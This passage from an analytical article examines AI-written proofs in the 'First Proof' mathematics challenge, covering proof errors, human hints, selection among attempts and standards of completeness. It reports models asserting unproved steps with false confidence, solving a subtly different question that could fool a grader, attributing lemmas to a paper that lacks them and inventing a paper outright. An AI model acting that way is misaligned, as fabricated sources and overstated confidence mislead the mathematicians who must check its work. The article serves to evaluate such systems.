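Pachocki had said only that the six solutions had "a high chance of being correct". If each had a five-in-six chance, one failure would be expected, so by that measure OpenAI's overall estimate was reasonable. But readers could not tell from the estimate which proof would fail, and OpenAI evidently did not know either.

James Lee wrote that OpenAI was training the model to be more rigorous, so that it could think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". On problem 2, neither this training nor the company's checks before the announcement prevented a false claim. Lee also described the fields of problems 4 and 6, but not of problem 2, as "familiar to many of us", and the proofs of 4 and 6 have held up. OpenAI may have judged proofs more reliably where its staff knew the mathematics, but three problems are far too few to establish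 a pattern.

Google DeepMind's first judgments had errors too. Its email to the organisers on February 13 gave verdicts, some tentative, on nine of the proofs by Aletheia's two versions. The team later reversed three. It downgraded one proof from correct to inadequate after specialists read it more closely, and upgraded two from incorrect to correct. One of the upgrades corrected a miscommunication with an expert. The other was for a long proof of problem 7 that had arrived late. The team had too little expertise of its own to check it in time, so it had guessed that it was wrong.

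## What was wrong with other proofs that looked convincing?

ChatGPT's proof of problem 2 failed because of one false claim about the hard step. On problem 3, the models mostly answered a different question from the one asked. On problem 4, ChatGPT had a reasonable plan but asserted that its main step worked without proving it. On problem 7, several proofs, including one of Aletheia's, applied a familiar rule to spaces where it does not hold.

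### Problem 3: answering a different question

Lauren Williams contributed problem 3, which is about Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each state usually approaches a fixed value, and these values make up its stationary distribution.

The states in problem 3 are the possible orderings of a list of different whole numbers, such as 3, 2, 0. Each ordering has a target probability, which is an "interpolation ASEP polynomial" divided by an "interpolation Macdonald polynomial". Williams asked whether a "nontrivial" chain has these targets as its stationary distribution. By nontrivial she meant that the description of the jump probabilities should not use the interpolation ASEP polynomials.

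She needed this condition because the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm produces a chain for any target. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, with target probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. At each step, the chain selects one of the other two states with equal probability. If that state's target is at least as large as the current one's, the chain moves there. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the new target divided by the old one, and stays put the rest of the time.

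From A, for example, the chain picks B half the time and accepts the move with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so it goes from A to B with probability 1/3. The full set of probabilities is:

| Current state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If the chain is in A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then after one more jump it is in B with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before. The other two probabilities also stay the same, so the chain has the right stationary distribution. But filling in the table required knowing the targets first. Three other targets would have given another table just as easily, so we learn nothing from the chain about where the numbers came from. Williams wanted a rule that makes sense on its own, such as particles hopping around a ring, whose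 long-run behaviour turns out to match the polynomials.

The best answer in the organisers' tests was the Metropolis–Hastings chain. Williams dismisses it as trivial in comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published with the official solutions. Some answers disguised the chain slightly by replacing the polynomials with an equivalent formula from a paper by Ben Dali and Williams, which is like writing 3/6 instead of 1/2 in the table. The disguised version arguably obeys the wording of the question, and a grader who didn't know the formula could have mistaken it for a real solution.

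Other answers used the ordinary ASEP and Macdonald polynomials instead of the interpolation versions. Ayyer, Martin and Williams herself had already solved the ordinary version in a paper, with a particle model called the t-Push TASEP.

In both cases every step of the argument could be valid. To find the fault, a grader has to compare the final theorem with the question and know the field well enough to see that the difference matters. An ambiguous question can contribute to the error. Aletheia B's proof for problem 5 used an older meaning of "slice filtration", and the experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted agreed that the question was ambiguous. They classed the proof as a misinterpretation and didn't check whether it was otherwise correct.

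### Problem 4: asserting the main step

Nikhil Srivastava's problem 4 is to determine whether an inequality about the roots of polynomials is true. The quantity Φ(p) is defined for a polynomial p of degree n with distinct real roots λ₁, …, λₙ. Each root λᵢ contributes the square of the sum of 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) over all the other roots λⱼ, and Φ(p) is the total of these squares. It is large when some roots are close together, so 1/Φ(p) is a rough measure of how spread out the roots are.

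The problem also uses a way of combining two polynomials of degree n into a third, written p ⊞ q. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the coefficients of xⁿ⁻ⁱ in p and xⁿ⁻ʲ in q, with a₀ = b₀ = 1, the coefficient of xⁿ⁻ᵏ in p ⊞ q is the sum, over all i + j = k, of

(n − i)! (n − j)! / (n! (n − k)!) × aᵢbⱼ.

Srivastava asked whether, when p and q have only real roots,

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q).

The answer is yes. The two sides are equal when p = x² − a² and q = x² − b². The roots of p are a and −a, so Φ(p) = (1/(2a))² + (1/(2a))² = 1/(2a²), and 1/Φ(p) = 2a². Similarly, 1/Φ(q) = 2b². The formula gives p ⊞ q = x² − (a² + b²), so 1/Φ(p ⊞ q) = 2(a² + b²). With a = 3 and b = 4, the roots of p ⊞ q are 5 and −5, and the inequality is 50 ≥ 18 + 32.

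For cubics the two sides can differ. If p = x³ − x and q = (x − 1)²(x + 2), then 1/Φ(q) counts as 0 because q has a repeated root, and the inequality is 37/72 ≥ 2/9, or about 0.51 ≥ 0.22. Cubics are still fairly easy because, once each polynomial is shifted so that its roots add up to zero, adding coefficients gives p ⊞ q. From degree four on, products of coefficients also appear, and the problem becomes much harder.

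In the organisers' tests only ChatGPT 5.2 Pro tried the general case, in its answer to the prompt that discouraged web search. After three pages of standard facts, it set out to imitate a known proof of a similar result, Stam's inequality. For independent random quantities X and Y, Stam's inequality says that

1/I(X + Y) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y),

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply concentrated a distribution is. The resemblance is real, so this was a sensible place to start. In the known proof, due to Blachman, each random quantity has a "score function", the derivative of the logarithm of its probability density. The main step shows that the score of X + Y is an average of the score of X, given the value of X + Y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then finishes the proof.

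Polynomials have no X and Y, so someone adapting Blachman's proof has to invent a setting in which p, q and p ⊞ q are related in the same way. Srivastava identified this as the main difficulty. ChatGPT tried to use random matrices, because r = p ⊞ q is the average characteristic polynomial of the sum of two matrices, one of them randomly rotated. It collected some facts about r far from its roots. It then claimed, without giving details, that Φ(r) could be obtained from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r, and that "residue calculus" would complete the proof.

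A short calculation shows that the claim about residues is wrong. The residue at a root μ is the coefficient of 1/(x − μ). The function r′/r is the sum of 1/(x − μ) over all the roots, so its derivative is minus the sum of 1/(x − μ)². This has no 1/(x − μ) terms, so all the residues are zero for every polynomial, but Φ(r) is never zero. Srivastava wrote that the sequence of steps "did not make sense to me".

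He also gave two reasons why the strategy couldn't succeed even with the details filled in. First, ChatGPT considered only the score function of r and never mentioned those of p and q, although the inequality compares all three polynomials. Second, the argument never used the fact that p ⊞ q has only real roots whenever p and q do. A correct proof must use this fact, because the inequality is false for polynomials in general. For example, it fails for x³ − 3x and x³ + 2x + 1, the second of which has two complex roots. The left side is about −1.28 and the right side about −0.15.

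With this sort of test, a grader can rule out a proof without finding the faulty line. But Srivastava could apply it only because he already knew which facts a correct proof needs. Daniel Spielman's description of Gemini's answer to problem 6 suggests a similar failure. Some correct statements led up to a very vague explanation of how to finish, and he doubted that anyone could turn the approach into a proof.

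OpenAI's internal model later proved the inequality. Its accepted proof, which OpenAI posted in its collection of attempts, *First Proof?* (2026), also uses residues, but of a function that works, (p″)²/(4pp′). Its residue at each root of p is exactly the square that appears in Φ(p). Since all the residues add up to zero, the proof can replace the sum over roots with a sum over the points ν₁, …, νₙ₋₁ where p′ is zero:

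Φ(p) = (n/4) × (1/w₁ + … + 1/wₙ₋₁), where wᵢ = −n p(νᵢ)/p″(νᵢ).

Because p has n different real roots, it is positive at each local maximum and negative at each local minimum, so every wᵢ is positive. For x² − a², the only such point is 0, and w₁ = a².

The proof then shows that each w for p ⊞ q is a weighted average of the w's for p plus a weighted average of the w's for q. The weights form two square tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1. The inequality then follows in a few lines because 1/x is convex. The proof needs real roots to show that the weights aren't negative, and it uses p and q throughout, so it has both of the things Srivastava found missing from ChatGPT's attempt.

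### Problem 7: a familiar rule outside its range

Shmuel Weinberger's problem 7 is about manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary flat space near each point. A manifold's fundamental group describes the different ways of travelling around it in loops. Unwrapping all the loops gives a larger space called the universal cover. The group acts on this space, and every element except the identity moves every point.

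Weinberger asked about groups called uniform lattices, such as the symmetry groups of repeating patterns in hyperbolic space. If a uniform lattice contains an element γ that is its own inverse, like a half-turn, can the lattice be the fundamental group of a closed manifold (one that is finite in extent and has no edge) whose universal cover is acyclic over the rational numbers? Acyclic here means that homology with rational coefficients detects no holes in the cover, so by this measure the cover looks like a single point. The answer is no.

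Several AI proofs reached this answer with the Euler characteristic. For a surface made of polygons, this is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. For a cube, it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Treating each point of the cube's surface as the same as the point opposite gives a new surface with half as many corners, edges and faces, so its characteristic is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The cube's surface is called a two-fold cover of the new surface because two points of the cube's surface correspond to each point of the new one. In general, a two-fold cover has twice the Euler characteristic of the space it covers, because each piece of that space has two copies in the cover.

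In problem 7, γ pairs up the points of the universal cover, so the universal cover is a two-fold cover of the space made by identifying the points in each pair. The universal cover looks like a point, so its Euler characteristic is 1. If the doubling rule applied, 1 would be twice a whole number, and this contradiction would complete the proof.

But the universal cover has infinitely many pieces, so its Euler characteristic can't be found by counting them. Mathematicians instead define it through homology, as the alternating sum of the numbers of independent holes in each dimension. The two definitions agree for finite spaces, but for infinite ones the doubling rule can fail even when the homology version is well defined.

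As an example, Weinberger took an ordinary sphere and the map that sends each point to the opposite one. This map is an involution, meaning that it undoes itself when repeated. He then attached infinitely many more spheres in pairs, with the involution swapping the two spheres in each pair. Each sphere encloses a hole. For each swapped pair, the involution leaves the sum of the two holes unchanged and reverses their difference. The original sphere adds one more hole that the involution reverses.

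The next step is to fill the holes by attaching solid balls, also in swapped pairs. Each pair of balls removes one unchanged combination and one reversed combination. With finitely many spheres, a reversed combination would always be left over. With infinitely many, the leftover can be matched with the first unchanged combination, the next reversed one with the second, and so on, so no holes remain that rational homology can detect. The space and its quotient by the involution now both have the rational homology of a point, so both have Euler characteristic 1, although the doubling rule would require the space's to be twice the quotient's.

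Aletheia A made this mistake in a more technical form. Sun traced it to a sentence stating that for certain covers "the compactly supported Euler characteristic is strictly multiplicative". The compactly supported version is a variant often used for infinite spaces. Here χ is this number, U is the universal cover and Y is its quotient by γ. Aletheia A correctly showed that L, a number describing how γ acts on the cohomology of U, is 1 or −1, and then used a correct formula, χ(Y) = (χ(U) + L)/2. Combining this formula with the doubling rule, χ(U) = 2χ(Y), forces L to be 0, which looks like the contradiction the proof needs.

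Without the doubling rule there is no contradiction. χ(U) is also 1 or −1, so by the formula χ(Y) is 1, −1 or 0, all of which are possible. The false sentence was easy to miss because it came with a list of technical conditions, as a textbook theorem would, but the conditions weren't strong enough. Aletheia A also offered a second argument, but Feng and colleagues found that both arguments reduced to the same claim, so the second gave no independent support.

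The public models' proofs contained a related false lemma, which appeared as Theorem 4 in one answer and Lemma 5 in another. It concerned the Lefschetz number, which generalises the Euler characteristic from spaces to maps. On a finite space, a map that moves every point has Lefschetz number 0. Weinberger's counterexample to the models' version was a map that shifts every point of an infinite line by the same amount. It moves every point, but its Lefschetz number, as the models defined it, is −1.

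Weinberger also explained why patching the lemma wouldn't have helped. The proofs used only two facts about the manifold, that it is finite and that it satisfies Poincaré duality, a symmetry between holes of low and high dimension. But Jim Fowler constructed spaces that have both properties, at least as measured by rational homology, and whose fundamental groups are lattices of the kind the proofs claimed to rule out. If the two facts were enough for a proof, Fowler's spaces couldn't exist. A correct proof therefore has to use a property that manifolds have and these spaces lack.

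Public submissions had trouble with the same problem. *Problem 07*, a text on Althofer's website headed "Final Version (with Corrections)", claims to prove more than Weinberger asked. According to its theorem, no closed manifold with a rationally acyclic universal cover can have an element like γ in its fundamental group, whether or not the group is a lattice. This should make a reader suspicious, because the accepted proof relies heavily on the lattice assumption. The title of OpenAI's attempt, "Uniform lattices with 2–torsion arising as fundamental groups of closed manifolds", suggests that the model gave the opposite answer, yes.

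### Aletheia B's correct proof of problem 7

Aletheia B's proof avoids the fallacy by moving the argument from the infinite universal cover to two closed manifolds. A lattice Γ acts on X, a curved space without holes. The element γ fixes at least one point of X, as a half-turn fixes its centre, but it fixes no point of the universal cover of the supposed manifold. Aletheia B chose a finite-index subgroup of Γ whose only element of finite order is the identity. Dividing the universal cover and X by this subgroup produces closed manifolds M₀ and X₀, along with a map from M₀ to X₀ that is compatible with γ.

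The map has a degree D, the number of times M₀ wraps around X₀, counted with sign. D isn't zero, because the map matches the rational homology of M₀ with that of X₀. The proof then derives two incompatible facts about D.

The first is that D is even. If γ fixes a point of X₀, it permutes the points of M₀ that the map sends there and fixes none of them, so they come in pairs. For a map in general position, D has the same parity as the number of these points. Aletheia B reached this conclusion with a more advanced theorem, which relates the cohomology of a space with an involution to that of its fixed points.

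The second is that D is 1 or −1. Aletheia B compared the signatures of the two manifolds. A signature counts the plus and minus signs in a quadratic form that records how parts of a manifold intersect. Multiplying a form by a positive number doesn't change its signs (2x² has one plus sign, like x²). The map from M₀ to X₀ multiplies the form by D, so the signatures agree up to the sign of D, however large D is. This also holds for a refined signature that keeps track of the fundamental group. By a 1988 theorem of Kasparov, for groups like this one the refined signature determines enough of the homology to show that M₀ wraps around X₀ exactly once, in one direction or the other.

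No integer is both even and equal to 1 or −1, so the supposed manifold can't exist. The signature step uses a formula that holds for manifolds but not for every space with Poincaré duality, so Fowler's examples don't contradict the proof. The proof makes one assumption that the problem doesn't state, that Γ is a group of matrices. Sun noted that specialists in the field take this for granted.

All three experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted judged Aletheia's proof for problem 7 correct. The team had first guessed that it was wrong, based on experience with solutions of similar complexity. The proof arrived late because the problem needed about ten times as much computation as the team had seen on any earlier problem. The part of Aletheia that writes proofs took much longer than usual, and its drafts needed more rounds to get past the part that checks them.

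That was a reasonable guess. The team had already confidently rejected Aletheia A's proof of the same statement, and most long AI proofs of hard theorems were wrong at the time. The writing wouldn't have reassured readers either. In the proof, D "must rigidly be an even integer", and the argument ends with a "terminal geometric and algebraic contradiction". The proof also misattributes one of its main tools, calling it the "Atiyah–Borel Localization Theorem", and Feng and colleagues had to supply the right reference.

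### Why checking took so long

Howlett reported that the organisers could get a confidently written proof of every problem from the public models, whether or not the proof was correct, and that experts would need days to check the outside submissions. Fluent technical writing is normally some evidence that the author understands the subject, because few people can write that way without understanding it. Language models can write fluently in support of any statement, true or false, so a grader has to ignore the style and check each line.

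Much of the content was right, which made the errors harder to find. In the organisers' tests on problem 8, which asks how to smooth a surface made of flat faces, the best answers handled the corners much as the official solution did. Mohammed Abouzaid could tell that something was missing before he found the specific error, because the answers put the corners and edges into standard positions separately and never checked that the positions were compatible. He still found the error in one answer only "after a careful reading". ChatGPT or Gemini had claimed that one could surround the edges and the corners with regions that don't overlap. This is plainly impossible, because every edge ends at a corner, but the claim was in the third step of an otherwise competent argument.

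Checking each deduction isn't always enough either. Martin Hairer found that on problem 1 the model sometimes started from the false statement that a certain measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a simpler one, then correctly deduced the wrong answer from it. Andrew Blumberg saw lemmas attributed to a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that doesn't contain them. In one run on problem 5, the model invented a paper and credited it with the result. A reader can detect an invented source only by looking for it, and confirming that an obscure paper doesn't exist takes longer than finding a real one.

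The thousands of pages of garbage that Litt described amount to hundreds of pages of wrong mathematics for each of the eight or so solved problems. A wrong proof can take a specialist as long to read as a correct one, or longer, because the specialist keeps trying to understand a step that doesn't make sense. Authors normally do some of the checking themselves before they ask a colleague to read their work, but people who post unchecked AI proofs leave all of it to the reader.

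Because experts have so little time for checking, Feng and colleagues suspected that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if more of its answers were right. They called reliability the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics, so they built Aletheia with the option to abstain.

Readers can also save time by distrusting long AI proofs in general, but they may then reject correct ones. If Google DeepMind had not checked its guess about Aletheia B's proof of problem 7, its count would have been five and the pooled count seven.

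## Does a proof count if people guided the model or chose among its attempts?

A correct proof may not count under the organisers' definition, which requires the AI system to produce it autonomously. OpenAI's staff exchanged messages with their model while it worked on the problems. Google DeepMind's staff did not, but people at both companies chose among finished proofs.

### Four kinds of help

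A proof most clearly fails the definition when a person supplies an idea, for example by telling the model to use a theorem or construction that hasn't appeared in its work.

Whether a proof counts is harder to decide when the idea was the model's own. A person may read several failed attempts, notice that one was promising, and tell the model to go back to it. The person adds no new mathematics but decides which idea deserves more work, and a lot of research consists of decisions like that. The definition doesn't mention retries, but it excludes help in isolating the core of the problem, which could cover a suggestion that narrows the search enough.

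A person can also ask the model to explain a step. Feng and colleagues pointed out that referees ask human authors for clarification all the time. They thought an AI's proof could still count as autonomous after such an exchange, at least if the full transcript was available and observers agreed that the person had added no mathematical ideas. But they also noted that on problems this hard, it takes an expert to know which points are weak enough to ask about.

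Even a neutral question can reveal a lot about where a proof goes wrong. The only serious error in ChatGPT's proof of problem 2 was a supposedly standard result about the existence of a certain function. Someone who asked the model for more detail on that result would have supplied no new mathematics, but would have indicated which of its many claims might be wrong.

Finally, people can choose which of several attempts to submit. Unlike the other kinds of help, selection leaves no trace in the proof or even in the whole conversation that produced it, so a reader can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of fifty.

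### How OpenAI got its proofs

OpenAI said on February 20 that its procedure involved "limited human supervision". Staff prompted successive versions of a model that was still in training, and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. For some attempts, they got feedback from experts and then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of the proof to make it easier to verify. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. The company conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

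The account doesn't identify which problems involved these interventions or give the number of attempts. A reader can't tell, for example, whether the proof of problem 4 came from a single prompt or a week of suggestions.

The exchanges with ChatGPT are probably the least troubling part, because a person who only copies text between two models does by hand what a scaffold does automatically, and people generally accept scaffolds as autonomous. But the person still decides when to stop and which objections to pass on.

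It matters more that the model kept changing. OpenAI's five proofs came from several versions, and the account gives no score for the last version working alone on all ten problems.

*DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a hostile commentary that Google's Gemini largely wrote, goes further and accuses OpenAI of training the model on the ten problems. OpenAI's account gives no sign of this. It describes a model that was in training anyway and that staff tested repeatedly as it improved. Repeated testing weakens an evaluation, but much less than training on the test problems does.

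### What problem 6 asks

Problem 6 is the most disputed case of whether OpenAI's staff supplied an idea. Judging how much their hint helped requires a rough understanding of how a proof of the problem works.

A set S of points in a graph is ε-light if, for every way of assigning numbers to the graph's points, the edges inside S contribute at most a fraction ε of the total squared difference along all edges. Daniel Spielman asked for an ε-light set of at least cεn points in every graph with n points, where the constant c > 0 is the same for every graph.

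The complete graph, in which every two points have an edge between them, shows why the target is a multiple of εn. Suppose S has s points, where s is at least 2. Put 1 on one point of S, −1 on another, and 0 on all the rest. The edge between the two chosen points contributes 2² = 4. Each of the two also has an edge to each of the other n − 2 points, and each of those edges contributes 1. The total is 4 + 2(n − 2) = 2n. The same calculation inside S gives 2s, so the edges inside S contribute a fraction s/n. S can therefore be ε-light only if s is at most εn. With 100 points and ε = 0.1, that means at most 10 points. (A single point has no edges inside it and always passes.)

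In the organisers' tests, ChatGPT offered the weaker result that c can't be larger than 1/2. A graph made of separate pairs, each joined by one edge, shows this. If S contains both points of a pair, assigning 1 to one of them and 0 to every other point makes the whole total come from inside S. So S can have at most one point from each pair, or n/2 in all, even when ε is very close to 1.

Choosing S at random doesn't always work, so a proof needs a more careful way to pick the points. If each point goes into S with probability ε, both ends of an edge are in S with probability ε². For any particular choice of numbers, the edges inside S then contribute a fraction ε² of the total on average, which is below ε. But the same S has to meet the limit of ε for every choice of numbers. In a large graph of separate pairs, a random set will almost certainly contain both points of some pair, and one such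 pair is enough to break the limit.

### The barrier argument

Joshua Batson, Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava devised a method for making this kind of careful choice. They used it to show that every graph can be approximated by one with far fewer edges. The method builds a matrix one piece at a time while keeping its eigenvalues below a bound. In problem 6, the largest eigenvalue is the largest fraction of the total that the edges inside S can contribute for any choice of numbers, so S is ε-light exactly when no eigenvalue is above ε.

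Watching only the largest eigenvalue isn't enough, because many others may creep up just behind it until there is no room to add anything. The barrier method instead tracks a sum over the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, with a ceiling u:

1/(u − λ₁) + 1/(u − λ₂) + …

This sum grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches the ceiling. For example, with a ceiling of 1, the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5 give 2 + 2 = 4, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 10 + 1.1 = 11.1, although both pairs add up to 1. If the sum stays below a fixed bound, every eigenvalue stays below the ceiling by at least a fixed margin.

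Each step raises the ceiling slightly, which makes the sum smaller, and then adds a new piece, which makes it larger. The proof has to show that some piece increases the sum by no more than raising the ceiling reduced it. It does this by averaging the increase over all the candidates. If the average is small enough, at least one candidate's increase must be too, and the proof doesn't have to identify which.

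Spielman's official solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues published with the others, uses a modified version of this argument. Take a graph with 4,200 points and ε = 0.1. The proof starts with a single point and a ceiling of ε/2 = 0.05. It then adds ten points one at a time, raising the ceiling by 21/4,200 = 0.005 each time, so the ceiling ends at exactly 0.1. The result is an ε-light set of 11 points. In general the method gives a set of at least εn/42 points, so c = 1/42 works. (The complete graph of this size has an ε-light set of 420 points, but the proof has to work for every graph.)

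The proof depends on this modification. The original sum includes all 4,200 eigenvalues, which are zero at the start, so it would begin at 4,200/0.05 = 84,000. The averaging step works only if the sum is no more than about 200. Spielman noticed that a small set S can produce only a few nonzero eigenvalues, so he counted only the ten largest, and the sum begins at 10/0.05 = 200.

He also had to control a second quantity, a measure of how strongly S is connected to the rest of the graph. At each step, adding any one of more than half of the remaining points would keep this quantity within its limit, and adding any one of at least half would keep the barrier sum within its limit. At least one point must therefore meet both conditions, and the proof adds that point to S.

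A person who says "try a barrier argument" has named the right tool but has not said how to adapt it to the problem.

### The hint

OpenAI's accepted proof of problem 6 also uses a barrier argument, and the model had been prompted to try the method of Batson, Spielman and Srivastava. A person appears to have supplied a mathematical idea, which the organisers' definition excludes.

OpenAI's defence was that the model had come up with the method itself in earlier attempts, and the prompt only told it to return to that method. This agrees with the company's general account of suggesting retries. It is also plausible, since the method is well known and specialists would consider it for a question like problem 6. But James Lee wrote that many of his colleagues were familiar with the field of problem 6, so someone at OpenAI could also easily have thought of the method without the model's help.

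Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who followed the first round closely, judged that the hint fails the autonomy rule even on OpenAI's version of events. That seems right. A model that has failed with several approaches hasn't yet determined which one to pursue. Here an expert looked at the attempts and made that choice, which comes close to isolating the core of the problem for the model.

But Litt also argued that such a hint would be easy to automate. A program could collect the approaches that appear in a model's failed attempts and start a new run for each, telling the model to pursue it. If there were eight approaches and only one could work, the program would need eight runs where an expert's hint needs one, so the hint would have saved computing time without adding anything the system lacked. This assumes that the system can recognise the one good proof among the eight results.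 OpenAI's mistake on problem 2 shows that this could not be taken for granted in February.

OpenAI tried something similar after the deadline, adding an appendix to its collection of proofs with prompts meant to simulate what staff had typed during the week. For the published proofs, OpenAI wrote, "we orchestrated the model work manually", according to the passages quoted in *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*. The appendix then describes an automatic procedure built from fixed templates. One template tells the model to solve the problem, with a blank for an approach to pursue. Another asks for a careful check and a list of gaps, and a third tells the model that a referee found problems it must address.

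OpenAI expected this procedure to give results of roughly the same quality, but The Stack reported that the company had tested it on only one of the proofs, so there is little evidence for the expectation. The procedure also leaves a blank for an approach, and the dispute is over who supplies that approach. The procedure is autonomous if a model fills in the blank, but a person who fills it in is giving the model a hint.

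Litt's two points are compatible, because the first is about how OpenAI obtained its proof in February and the second is about what such a model could probably have done with better software. Only the first matters to a count of autonomous solutions, which should therefore leave out problem 6. Aletheia returned nothing for that problem, so excluding OpenAI's proof lowers the pooled count from eight to seven.

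### Cursor's proof

A later proof of problem 6 seems to have involved less human help. Michael Truell, a founder of Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software, announced that its system had solved the problem after running for four days with no hints. According to gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem?* (2026), the team used the same scaffold that had built a web browser a few weeks earlier, and Truell described the result as stronger than the official one. "Stronger" here would most naturally mean a constant larger than 1/42.

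If the claim holds up, it is good evidence for Litt's second point, because the scaffold selected which approaches to continue without human guidance. It would not show that OpenAI's model could have succeeded without the hint, because Cursor used a different system.

There are reasons to be cautious about this report, since gu-log is a blog retelling a social media post and names no mathematician who had checked the proof. The report appeared on March 5, almost three weeks after Spielman's solution went online, and doesn't mention whether the system could search the web during its four days. If the system had read the official proof, it would have had a much better hint than OpenAI's model received, although a proof that goes beyond the official one can't simply be a copy of it.

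### How Google DeepMind got its proofs

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, kept people out of the process until it was over. They gave Aletheia each problem exactly as it was worded in the organisers' file. An automated filter then checked the output and produced the final document, so nobody had to edit even the formatting. The team did not ask Aletheia about steps they didn't understand. They published the raw prompts and outputs with a short chart showing which messages came from a person and which from a machine.

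On problem 8, some of the experts wanted more detail at one step, but the team's strict rules didn't allow anyone to ask Aletheia for it. A single question might have produced the detail or shown that Aletheia couldn't provide it.

The team chose one preferred solution for each problem from the outputs of Aletheia's two versions, a choice they said "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". Their claim of "absolutely no human intervention" therefore covers the writing of the proofs, but the score of six also depends on human selection.

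They had also started a third version, which made the system use more computation on each proof, but stopped it to save money after it produced proofs of problems 2 and 9. To keep to two attempts per problem, they waited until the evening of February 13 to run version B on problems 2, 5 and 9, and did not read those outputs until after the deadline. The precaution made little difference for problems 2 and 9, where every version's proof was correct.

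DeepMind's paper includes one example of guided work, which the team kept separate from Aletheia's score. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, two of its authors, used the public Gemini 3 Deep Think to solve problem 10. They drew several samples and had the model combine the best ones. The resulting algorithm was as efficient as Aletheia A's and took much less computation to find. Feng and colleagues called this "not strictly autonomous", although the two men had apparently only sampled, selected and combined the model's answers. By that standard, some of OpenAI's proofs would not be strictly autonomous even if nobody had given the model a hint.

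The table compares the help that people gave in the three main efforts.

| Kind of help | Organisers' definition | Organisers' tests | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying an idea | Excluded | No | Disputed for problem 6 | No |
| Suggesting a retry of the model's own approach | Not mentioned | No | Sometimes | No |
| Asking for clarification | Not mentioned | No | For some attempts | No |
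| Choosing the best attempt | Not mentioned | Yes, from up to four answers | For some problems | Yes, from two versions |

### How much selection is worth

Selection is the only kind of help that all three used, and its effect is easy to underestimate. If a model has a 20% chance of proving a result on each independent attempt, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The best of five attempts therefore succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 36% for the best of two and 89% for the best of ten.

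Suppose that all ten problems are like this. Someone who asks the model once per problem can expect two correct proofs, while someone who asks five times per problem and always picks a correct proof when there is one can expect between six and seven. The two counts would differ by about as much as the organisers' count of two and the companies' counts of five and six, even though the model is the same.

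A model can't solve some problems however often it tries. If it has a 40% chance of solving each of five of the ten problems and no chance on the other five, a single try at each still gives two correct proofs on average, but the best of five tries gives only 4.6. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail in the same way, as several did on problem 7 with the Euler characteristic, so extra attempts add less than the calculation suggests.

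Aletheia's results show directly how much it helped to choose among attempts. Version A solved four problems and version B five, if one accepts the majority view on problem 8. Both versions solved problems 2, 9 and 10, but only one version solved each of problems 5, 7 and 8. Choosing between the versions at random for each problem would have given 4.5 correct proofs on average. The experts picked the better proof each time and got six, a gain of 1.5.

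The organisers also chose among attempts. To follow a clear protocol, Abouzaid and colleagues decided not to interact with the models or repeat a query, but they reported the best of up to four answers to each problem. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being correct, at least one of four would be correct 59% of the time. With only one answer per problem, they might have found fewer than two correct proofs.

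No such correction is possible for OpenAI, because "a few attempts" could mean three or eight, and the company also tried successive versions of its model.

Whether selection should count against a system depends on who does the selecting. A scaffold that generates twenty drafts and rejects nineteen has to separate good proofs from bad ones without human help, so even a user with no expertise can benefit. Otherwise, a specialist has to do that work. At a 20% success rate, five attempts at each of ten problems produce about 40 wrong proofs, and someone has to read enough of each to reject it. For a mathematician trying to prove a lemma, that reading may take longer than finding a proof without AI.

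### Dividing the credit

Human and AI work was hardest to separate in submissions from outside the companies. Howlett reported that several seemed to result from weeklong dialogues, which mathematicians then checked. Lauren Williams asked him, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The organisers had no method for this. According to Scientific American's podcast, they had originally wanted a much simpler test, in which someone asks an AI the question and sees whether it answers.

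Calculating the percentage of words the model wrote would not help much in judging how much the person contributed. In a conversation of a hundred messages, the person may have written two hundred words and the model fifty thousand, but the word count is misleading if one of the person's sentences named the method that worked. Asking whether the model could have continued without the person is not enough either, because nobody reran the conversation without the person's messages. The organisers avoided the question in the formal test of their second round by barring human input.

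Complete transcripts would have been the best available evidence in February, but the organisers had only asked for them, not required them. A dated transcript for problem 6 would show whether the model or a person mentioned the barrier method first, how far the model had got with it, and how many other approaches the person passed over. People could then at least argue from the same facts. But The Stack reported that OpenAI had not kept clear records of its transcripts, and prompts written afterwards to simulate the exchanges can't establish who thought of what.

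To judge how much participants chose among a model's attempts, readers would need a list of every run the participants started, including the ones they abandoned. Even a full transcript of the successful run would not be enough. DeepMind came close to providing such a list when it disclosed its third version, although leaving that version out would not have changed the score.

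## How complete must a proof be to count?

Experts can disagree about whether a model's proof is complete even when nobody helped the model. They disagreed most openly about problem 8, where five experts accepted Aletheia's proof and two called it incomplete. Problem 5 raised the same question of completeness, and its wording was also ambiguous.

### The minor-revisions standard

The organisers discussed their standard of rigor on Zulip, in a thread titled "Mathematical standard". Feng and colleagues cited that thread and took "correct" to mean "publishable after minor revisions, within the established range of the peer review process". They did not claim that Aletheia's proofs were ready to publish without revision.

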